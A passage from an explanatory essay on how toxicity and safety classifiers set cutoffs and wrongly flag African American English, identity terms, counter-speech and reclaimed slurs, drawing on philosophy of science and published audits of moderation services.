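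The best-known reply is *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), in which Jeffrey argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe enough depends on whether it is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A scientist who doesn't know how people will use a result can't know how much harm a mistake would do.

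This is a good argument against a universal cutoff. A provider sells the same scores to children's games and to archives of war crimes, and can't know how serious an error is in each. It also suggests an easy division of labour, in which the provider reports a probability and the deployer makes the value judgment.

Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that anyone who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7. This argument seems weak, because people can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a further claim about their confidence, and a classifier can score a message without anyone accepting anything about that message. Still, someone at the provider had to decide that the classifier was accurate enough to release, and a mistake in that decision also harms people. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies inductive risk to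 this kind of judgment, using the example of a challenge to predict people's life outcomes with machine learning. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could harm the people a policy is meant to help.

Douglas (2000) raises a stronger objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showing that value judgments can enter before there is any probability to report. Douglas looks at studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. False positives lead to too much regulation, which costs industry money, and false negatives lead to too little, which damages public health. As in moderation, the two errors harm different people.

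In an influential 1978 study, pathologists examined slides of rat livers and recorded which had tumours. Experts re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different counts each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review settled disagreements about some slides by majority vote, and their results led Maine to relax its rules. A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as harmless lowers the apparent risk, and a regulator who sees only the final figures can't undo that choice.

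Annotators are in much the same position when they label borderline messages. Suppose 100 messages score 0.7, which is calibrated because annotators labelled 70 of them harmful. If a stricter definition of harm had excluded 20 of those 70, the calibrated score would be 0.5. A deployer with a cutoff of 0.6 would block all 100 messages under the first definition and none under the stricter one, without changing its view of how bad each kind of error is.

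Hiding who wrote each message is only a partial remedy. Douglas notes that pathologists could recognise the slides from heavily dosed rats by other signs of liver damage, and most of the borderline cases were on those slides. Annotators can also recognise a dialect from the text alone. If borderline messages are more common in one dialect, a habit of treating all doubtful messages as harmful will mostly affect its speakers.

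A provider that only returns scores is therefore partly in the position Jeffrey describes. It can let the deployer decide how bad each kind of error is, but it has already chosen a definition of harm and a way of handling doubtful cases. Many providers go further by adding yes-or-no flags, recommended cutoffs or coarse levels such as "low" and "medium". Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientific advisers also have to make value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. A provider could reduce the problem by publishing its labelling instructions and how often annotators disagreed. A deployer could then see which scores depend on contested labels, though changing those scores would require different labels.

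### Choosing which errors to make

Douek argues that moderation on a large platform always means choosing which errors to make. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on about 1.1 million pieces of content a day, excluding spam and fake accounts. If only 1% of those actions were mistaken, 11,000 a day would be wrongful. Earlier that year, the company had banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scam advertisements still ran. Douek thinks examples of both errors prove little, since there will always be some, and that people should instead ask how many of each are acceptable and which kind the platform should prefer.

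Platforms already weigh these errors in private. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, has said its staff test proposed rules on random samples to see how many harmless posts they would catch. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, publicly discussed how to set a threshold when it released a tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse. Even for this material, a looser match isn't always better, because false alarms take up investigators' time and can delay help for real victims. Cloudflare let each customer choose a threshold and said this would catch more abuse than one global setting.

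Douek gives spam filtering as an example of a trade-off that people have accepted. Spam filters regularly stop legitimate email, and early critics worried about free speech, but few people now object. The example is helpful but easy, because almost everyone who sends email also receives it, so the people who lose messages to the filter are also the people it protects. With hate speech, a looser rule can benefit one group while another is the target of most of what the rule misses.

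Critics of balancing say such different losses have no common unit. Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. If that is right, C_block / C_miss is a ratio of things that can't be compared, and the formula looks more precise than it is. Douek thinks the critics exaggerate and that courts which claim to avoid balancing do it anyway. But Douek declines to offer a mathematical formula and defends balancing only as a practical necessity. That limited defense seems right. A platform that blocks at 0.8 has acted as if some ratio were correct, and working out that ratio lets people dispute it but doesn't show that it is justified.

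Others object that platforms have no right to make these choices because they are unelected businesses with their own interests. Douek accepts much of this, and asks, "Who is anyone to plan to get decisions about free speech wrong?" But governments can't make millions of decisions a day, and in many cases their constitutions forbid them to try. Douek proposes that platforms give reasons for their rules, publish their error rates and let users challenge mistakes. In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argues that regulation should focus on decisions about the system's design, made before any individual case arises. A cutoff is one of these decisions, and publishing it would let speakers and targets criticise the choice, although it would not by itself give them any part in making it.

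Accepting some errors could also excuse careless ones. In 2020 Facebook left up a militia's page calling for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, 66% of all reports about events that day. Douek treats this as a failure of the system, so people need public error rates to tell bad luck from neglect.

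The cost formula has the same weakness, because it holds the classifier fixed. Spending more on the classifier can reduce both kinds of error. Douglas makes the same point about animal studies, where testing more rats would reduce both false positives and false negatives. Expense is a serious obstacle there, since a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Platforms face limits too, but a company that defends its cutoff as the best available compromise should also say how much it would cost to reduce both errors.

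## Do classifiers flag some dialects more than others?

Several classifiers flag messages in African American English (AAE) more often than messages in standard American English, even when the messages are harmless. The size of the gap depends on the classifier and the dialect, and in some recent tests it disappears or slightly reverses.

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and it has its own grammar. "She at the library studying" and "I ain't bothering nobody" are both grammatical in AAE. Not all Black Americans speak AAE, some people who speak it aren't Black, and many speakers switch between AAE and standard English.

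### Studies of tweets

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. Crowdworkers had sorted about 25,000 tweets in one collection into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the other into hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Neither collection recorded dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that Su Lin Blodgett and others had trained on 60 million tweets. It learned from the tweets' locations and US census data which words are typical of areas with more Black or more white residents.

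The more likely a tweet was to be in AAE, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second). The correlation with hate speech in the first collection was close to zero, so its annotators seem to have found AAE rude rather than hateful.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. The second wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in the English typical of white users. Some of the first classifier's errors are not wrongful blocks, because annotators had called some of the tweets hate speech instead, and marking those as offensive only puts them in the wrong category.

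Perspective had a similar problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though AAE speakers understand the two sentences as equally harmless.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple classifier on each of five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language Blodgett's model strongly associated with Black or white Americans. Every classifier flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often in at least one category. The widest gap was for offensive language, where one classifier flagged 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. One classifier flagged white-aligned tweets as racist more often than Black-aligned ones, but it flagged fewer than 1% of either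 group as racist.

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the figures show how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets, not how often the classifiers were wrong. Vocabulary could explain part of the gap. The form of the n-word that ends in "-a", which Black speakers often use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained this word, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, one classifier still marked 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

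### How labels pass the bias to a model

Bias can enter before anyone labels a tweet. Abuse is rare, so researchers look for examples by searching for words that often appear in abusive messages, and some of those words are also common in friendly AAE. Davidson led the work on the 25,000-tweet collection, which started from a list of hate terms and overrepresented AAE. A disproportionate share of its AAE tweets contained a listed word, so the collection gave classifiers few examples of ordinary, harmless AAE to train on.

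Annotators read each tweet with little or no context. To find out how much this matters, Sap and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and instructions encouraged a third to consider the author's likely race. The first group said in 42.5% of its ratings that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. Workers were offended themselves in 26.9% of ratings in the first group and 18.0% in the race group, but seeing the dialect alone made no significant difference.

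The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know, but not which labels are right. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. An annotator who makes allowances for dialect could also excuse a tweet that really is insulting.

Annotators' beliefs are only weakly related to how they label AAE posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. White and Black participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives rated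 AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Beliefs mattered much more for posts with anti-Black content. Participants with more racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. A provider that ignores its annotators' attitudes may therefore build a classifier that misses a lot of anti-Black abuse. Hiring more Black annotators might not improve AAE labels much, but the evidence is limited because only 13% of the participants in the first study were Black and only five of its posts were in AAE.

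Training turns the labels into scores. Suppose, to take an invented example, that annotators call 10% of harmless tweets offensive, but 30% of harmless tweets that contain "ain't". A simple classifier like the ones Davidson and colleagues trained gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to get the log-odds that a tweet is offensive. The weight for "ain't" that best fits these labels multiplies the odds by about 3.9:

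(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 3.9

One AAE word with this weight raises a tweet's score from 0.2 to about 0.49. A second raises it to about 0.79, so a site with a cutoff of 0.7 blocks the tweet. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but training also pushes them to match the labels.

A standard accuracy test won't reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled the test messages. If they wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier flags it too, the test counts the flag as correct. The 46.3% figure excludes all of these tweets, so the true rate of wrongful flags in that collection could be higher.

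### One request in six varieties of English

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, reduced the problem of disputed labels by testing the same requests in different dialects. They studied filters that check prompts, the descriptions users write to tell an image generator what picture they want. They began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in AAE, Chicano English (a variety shaped by contact with Spanish), Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), Indian English and Jamaican English, which made 23,080 dialect prompts. Each rewritten prompt kept the label of the original.

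Three of the filters read the text of a prompt: NSFW-T, a small open classifier with a cutoff of 0.5; LatentGuard, which measures how closely a prompt resembles a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The table gives false-positive and miss rates calculated from the detection rates that Kim and colleagues report.

| Variety | NSFW-T, false positives | NSFW-T, misses | LatentGuard, false positives | LatentGuard, misses | OpenAI, misses |
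|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 28.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 11.9% | 8.1% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 23.9% | 2.8% | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Singlish | 21.3% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 58.1% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 30.6% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 26.8% | 6.5% | 58.3% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T's false-positive rate rose from 15.58% in standard English to 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. The rate was about the same for Indian English and fell by almost half for Jamaican English, so the filter doesn't wrongly flag every nonstandard variety more often.

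The table also shows that NSFW-T fails differently in AAE and Chicano English. In AAE, it wrongly flagged more harmless prompts but also caught more harmful ones, much as it would if the cutoff were lowered for AAE alone. In Chicano English, false positives rose by 28 percentage points while misses fell by less than 5, so the filter was much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A different cutoff might correct much of the problem in AAE but not the one in Chicano English.

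LatentGuard caught 52% of harmful prompts in AAE and 37% in standard English. Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" the harmful prompts in dialect, but catching more of them is an improvement. The wrongful blocks are of harmless prompts, and their rate roughly doubled in AAE, to 8.1%.

OpenAI's endpoint detected slightly less harm in every dialect, with the largest drops for Jamaican English (4.6 points) and AAE (3.1 points). It also detected less harm in Bavarian than in standard German, and less in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. Its miss rate was high in every variety, partly because more than a third of the harmful prompts in the test involve logos, cartoon characters or political subjects, which OpenAI's categories probably don't cover.

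The endpoint wrongly flagged no more than six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in any variety. But those prompts describe scenes such as food, animals and landscapes. They don't include friends swearing at each other, so the endpoint could still over-flag AAE in conversation.

Image generators can use safeguards other than text filters. Kim and colleagues tested one called PromptGuard, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt in numerical form. They found signs that it distorted harmless pictures much more often when the request was in dialect. The rate was about 50% for Chicano English, compared with 20% for standard English. Another method, which steers the picture as the generator draws it, showed no such increase. The measure is rough because it counts any large drop in how well the picture matches the request, which a change of style or layout can also cause.

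### Dialect or just unfamiliar spelling?

To test whether a filter reacts to dialect in particular or to any text that looks unusual, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard English prompts by changing, deleting and swapping letters. They used CLIP, a model that represents texts as points in a mathematical space, to measure the distance between each dialect version and its original. They then adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled version was equally far from the original, and averaged the results over five random sets of typos.

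The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate on harmless prompts by less than half a percentage point, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain a 28-point rise for Chicano English. In one example, a prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

The control gives a different result for the other two filters. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's false-positive rate by 3.1 points at the distance matched to AAE, which is most of the 4.3-point rise for AAE. For Jamaican English, typos raised the rate more than the dialect did. Typos also account for over half of the drop in OpenAI's detection of harm in Jamaican English and over a third of the drop for AAE. Kim and colleagues have strong evidence that NSFW-T reacts to dialect, but weaker evidence that the other two do.

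### Do other audits agree?

Audits of older classifiers mostly agree with the 2019 studies. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube data and two sets of interviews. It found that most of the tools were biased against AAE expressions, even after controlling for grammar and meaning.

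In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. The classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at every cutoff except the two extremes. Moving a single cutoff could therefore change how many people the bias affected, but no useful setting removed the gap. Nobody had checked whether all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which Ghimire assumes in calling the gap a difference in false-positive rates.

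Tests of general-purpose language models give less consistent results. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties, including 11 of English. The average "dialectal consistency" was 96%, but this measure compares only overall accuracy, so fewer misses in a dialect can offset extra wrongful flags. A model can also count as consistent if it is equally inaccurate in every dialect, and these models matched human ratings only 49% of the time.

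Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, measured whether chatbots refuse to answer, which differs from moderating other people's messages but also denies the speaker a service. They describe a "dialect jailbreak" in which writing in dialect sharply reduces refusals, which is true compared with users who state their race. Out of roughly 2,200 prompts in each condition, Google's Gemma-3-12B gave evasive non-answers to 630 when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the request was in AAE, and 95 when the request was in standard English and the user stated no identity. The last two rates are about 5% and 4%, so AAE speakers gained nothing over users who asked in standard English without stating an identity. Requests in Singlish, however, got only 16 evasive answers. The other model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, refused nothing in any condition.

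These tests differ in the task as well as the model, so they may not contradict one another. Bias can also enter a chatbot before anyone adds a moderation filter. Developers often train chatbots with reward models, which score possible answers by how much people would like them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American Language than on the English typical of white speakers, and often gave the African American Language version of a text a lower score.

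None of these audits tests recent guard models such as Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on messages that AAE speakers wrote themselves. Deployers therefore can't assume that these models have the bias of the 2019 classifiers or that newer training has removed it.

### How strong is the evidence?

These studies use real tweets but estimate their dialect. Blodgett's model relies on differences in vocabulary, so the tweets it gives the highest probability of being AAE may contain unusually many of the words that classifiers flag. Researchers also use its estimates differently. Sap and colleagues required a probability above 80% for each tweet, Davidson and colleagues averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) sometimes assigned each tweet to its most likely dialect.

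Besides tweets with estimated dialects, Sap and colleagues used 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey. One of their classifiers gave AAE tweets an average probability of 39% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by Black and white survey participants, the averages were 20% and 13.5%. This gap is much smaller, probably because Black participants wrote many of their tweets in standard English. The survey figure is a better guide to how the classifier treats Black users as a group, while the dialect figure may be closer to what someone who writes mainly in AAE would experience.

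Paired prompts have the opposite weakness. Their labels are more reliable, but their dialect is artificial. In the skateboard example, GPT-5.4 turned "dynamic jump trick" into "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", which is general slang rather than AAE grammar. In another prompt, it changed "exhausted" to "tired as hell". NSFW-T may be reacting partly to the slang and mild swearing that GPT-5.4 added.

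Kim and colleagues had a second model translate every dialect prompt back into standard English and found that 98.5% kept the same content. This shows the meaning survived, but the translation back could easily have removed the same slang. No native speakers checked the prompts, and Kim and colleagues don't claim the prompts represent any community's speech. Haq and Saldías changed only the instruction, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and left the rest of the prompt in standard English.

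Rewriting by fixed grammatical rules doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example from *DIA-HARM* (2026), a test of disinformation detectors in 50 English dialects, "A report said" becomes "Dem ah say" in Jamaican Creole. The false health claim is the same, but the sentence no longer attributes it to a report. A better approach is to keep only examples that annotators consider natural and that don't change the model's prediction, as *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) does. That paper studies how models continue text, not how they moderate it, and finds that double negatives such as "ain't nobody" most strongly trigger a switch to standard English.

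Different base rates could also explain the gap, since even an unbiased classifier would flag more AAE tweets if a larger share of them were abusive. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that testing this would require deep knowledge of each community's norms about swearing. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out different rates of abuse. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as abuse, since a site that bans all swearing will flag more messages from communities that swear casually, even if its classifier makes no mistakes.

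The priming experiment and the paired prompts are therefore important because both hold the content roughly constant and still find a difference. Together with the tweet studies, they are convincing evidence that some classifiers, and the labels used to train them, mark harmless AAE as offensive. They don't support a single figure for how large the difference is, and they are much weaker evidence about current commercial services.

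### Training on more dialect

Kim and colleagues also tested a remedy by retraining the kind of language model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts. They kept the total number of prompts fixed and varied the share in dialect. When they used only standard English, the false-positive rate for dialects differed from the rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training prompts (about 40) were in dialect, the gap fell to 0.12 points. With equal shares of all six varieties, the gap disappeared.

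When only 0.5% of the prompts were in dialect, the gap was 5.2 points. It fell to 3.0 when each variety was given equal weight in every training batch, and to 2.9 with a more complicated method that focuses on the worst-served group. Results varied so much across the ten training runs that even the drop from 5.2 to 3.0 could be due to chance.

Classifiers probably won't do as well with 40 prompts elsewhere. The retrained classifiers were often more than 99.9% accurate, which suggests the task was easy. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, so a classifier could do well by telling the sources apart. Real messages from one comment section would be harder to classify.

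Balanced data also helps only if the labels are right. Kim and colleagues gave their dialect prompts the same labels as the standard English originals, so no annotator could mistake dialect for harm. The 25,000-tweet collection had plenty of AAE, but the classifier Davidson and colleagues trained on it showed the largest gaps of the five. A provider that adds AAE messages but keeps the same labelling process could make the bias worse. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends including annotators who speak AAE or who understand that its typical words aren't toxic in themselves.

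Another option is to train the classifier to ignore signs of dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this with adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for relying on features that reveal whether a text is AAE. The training substantially reduced false positives for AAE with little loss of accuracy. Some loss may even be desirable if the labels used to measure accuracy are biased.

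Providers can also build a classifier for one community. *LionGuard 2* (2025) presents one for Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and reports better F1 scores than commercial and open systems across 17 test sets. A local classifier can still miss harm that general ones catch. The previous version, *LionGuard* (2024), flagged a local insult that OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective and Llama Guard missed. But it missed a post calling immigrants "leeches", which OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard caught.

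## Do identity words, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech cause false flags?

They do in most of the systems that researchers have tested. Classifiers often give high scores to harmless messages that mention a group such as gay people or Muslims, to reclaimed slurs, and to counter-speech that quotes the hate it condemns. Unlike dialect errors, which depend on how someone writes, these errors depend on what a message mentions, so they also affect people outside a group who write about it.

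### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. They traced this to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

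In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share holds for the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

(0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives 48% for "queer", 19% for "muslim", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual". The training data contained so few harmless comments with the word "gay" that the classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

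Identity words may cause false flags even when the training labels are correct. In the dialect studies, annotators marked harmless tweets as offensive, but Google says that most of Perspective's training comments with identity terms were toxic and that annotators had labelled them correctly. Jigsaw had checked those labels, and the model had done well on its test data, so the company learned of the false flags from users. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists other possible causes, including who uses a site, annotators' prejudices and how researchers choose comments to label.

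A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to fix this. In data like Wikipedia's, a comment containing "gay" is more likely to be toxic, so a classifier that handles context poorly will make fewer errors if it uses the word than if it ignores it. But people who write about being gay then get far more than their share of the wrongful blocks.

The harm from this bias also depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that a site that removes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

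As a remedy, they added harmless examples to the training data. These were 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, which they assumed were not toxic because they came from an encyclopedia. Raters checked 1,000 passages and agreed that 99.5% were not toxic. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting different identity words into templates such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else".

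After retraining, the sum of the differences between each word's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, which suggests that the improvement came from the harmless uses of the identity words. The classifier ranked ordinary comments almost as well as before. But most of the gap remained, and the method can only help with words someone has thought to list.

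In 2021, Röttger and others published HateCheck, a set of test cases for particular weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. According to *Lost in Moderation*, it showed that Perspective struggled with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs but had no systematic bias against particular groups. In a study of drag queens' tweets published the same year, Dias Oliva and others found that Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQIA+ communities and counter-speech.

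### Five commercial services in 2024

*Lost in Moderation* tests whether companies had fixed these well-known problems. Between March and August 2024, its researchers sent over five million queries, drawn from four collections of labelled text, to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. ToxiGen contains many machine-written sentences that express hate without slurs, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. HateXplain has short posts with more explicit hate, and Civil Comments has longer comments. The researchers tried to balance hateful and harmless messages, so hate was much more common than on an ordinary site.

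The table gives each service's false-positive rate, followed by its miss rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 44% / 20% | 8% / 8% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 77% / 4% | 58% / 2% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 61% / 10% | 20% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 6% / about 54% | 9% / 53% | 41% / 9% | 17% / 26% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 42% / 21% | 3% / 21% |

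The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, but that doesn't fit the 70.3% accuracy in the same row. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, that accuracy and a false-positive rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%, which is used here instead.

Perspective's result on ToxiGen shows how much a cutoff can matter. Its AUC was 82.9%, so a randomly chosen hateful sentence had about an 83% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% if the scores were random. That is a fair ranking, and better than Amazon's 79.2%. But Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences, while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Many hateful sentences evidently scored above most harmless ones but below the cutoff, whose value the paper doesn't state.

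Lowering the cutoff would catch more hate but also block more harmless messages. If the scores of hateful and harmless sentences each form a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 82.9% implies that the cutoff with equal error rates would miss about 25% of hateful sentences and block about 25% of harmless ones. On a site with 500 hateful and 9,500 harmless messages a day, misses would fall from 377 to 125, while wrongful blocks would rise from 114 to 2,375. The site would block about nine more harmless messages for every extra hateful one it caught.

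A site that blurs messages or sends them to moderators might accept that, but one that deletes them automatically probably shouldn't. Perspective's low false-positive rate on ToxiGen is also poor evidence that it can distinguish harmful sentences from harmless ones, since a high cutoff produces few wrongful blocks even with a mediocre classifier.

A service's error rates also change with the messages it receives. Jigsaw's Perspective wrongly flagged 3% of harmless messages in Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, and 42% of those in HateXplain. A deployer who relies on a provider's test results could therefore get a very different error rate on its own site.

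### Which groups the errors affect

To measure how well each service ranked messages about eight groups, the researchers mixed messages about each group with an equal number from the whole collection and calculated the AUC of the mixture. On ToxiGen, OpenAI scored between 82% and 93% for every group. Microsoft scored 71% for women but only 49% for LGBTQIA+ people, which is no better than chance and can't be fixed by changing the cutoff.

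Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. The audit's method may explain some of these errors. For each service, the researchers used the highest score among the categories they considered relevant, and their list for Google includes "Health" and "Religion & belief", which are topics rather than harms. If those scores counted, a harmless sentence about a synagogue could be flagged as hate. However, the researchers tested several configurations and say Google's false-positive rate stayed high.

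Comparing groups in this way is risky, because messages about one group may be harder to judge than messages about another. The researchers therefore also compared scores for sentences that differed only in the identity word. They used 34 pairs of words, such as "gay" and "straight", in about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on real posts. Averaged across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36.

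LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores on every service. The effect was especially large for "gay": sentences with the word scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight". At a cutoff of 0.7, a sentence that scored 0.5 with "straight" would pass, but an average increase would bring the "gay" version to 0.74 and get it blocked. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test. Terms for Latino people usually lowered scores compared with terms for white people, so not every minority term makes a wrongful block more likely.

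Two of the researchers read 928 wrongly flagged messages to find out what kinds of harmless message the services flagged. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral mentions of a group, 9% to 35% described a hateful topic or event without endorsing it, and 6% to 9% were counter-speech. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's wrongful flags and none of Perspective's or Google's.

These are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show how likely a piece of counter-speech is to be flagged. That also depends on how much counter-speech the collections contain. The readers also judged some of the messages hateful after all, including 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives.

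These figures describe the services in 2024. OpenAI has since introduced its omni-moderation model, and the Microsoft product tested was Azure Content Moderator, which is separate from the Azure AI Content Safety filter described earlier. The audit is good evidence that companies were still selling classifiers with this bias years after Jigsaw had described it, but it doesn't show how today's versions behave.

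### When the filter checks a story

A filter on a chatbot's output can stop a user from receiving a harmless story that mentions a group. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) measures this by dividing the false-positive rate for text about a group by the rate for all text. In the invented example, dialect speakers had a false-positive rate of 6% at a cutoff of 0.5, against 2.4% for everyone, so the ratio was 2.5.

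The researchers tested Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Google, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They used comments, tweets, and summaries of films and television episodes. To avoid labelling thousands of plots by hand, they treated a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or if the programme had an equivalent rating. They linked most films to groups through Wikipedia's categories, such as its list of LGBT-related films.

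The services were more likely to wrongly flag text about seven of the nine groups than other text, with some variation between services. The seven were men and white people as well as women, non-white people, LGBT people, disabled people and non-Christians. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. So false flags occur partly because filters react to talk about identity in general, even when the group isn't marginalized.

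The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. Services flagged text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, as sexual. So a deployer can't protect these groups by adjusting the hate cutoff alone. For example, a school that lowers its self-harm cutoff may block more harmless stories about disabled characters.

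The services wrongly flagged the longer texts less often than traditional comments and tweets, which is encouraging for generative AI. But they often flagged violence in television plots suitable for teenagers. Proebsting and colleagues deliberately left misses out of their measure, so a service could score well while letting through most hate.

For three of the collections, Proebsting and colleagues identified text about a group by searching for terms, some of which were slurs. Even a harmless text containing a slur is likely to score high, so part of the gap between groups in those collections may come from slurs rather than from neutral mentions of identity.

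### Community members disagree about reclaimed slurs

The right label for a post containing a reclaimed slur is often unclear. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (a slur against women). They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI. Each annotator judged posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed.

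The annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets. They also said whether the post was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, first assuming the author belonged to the group and then assuming the author did not.

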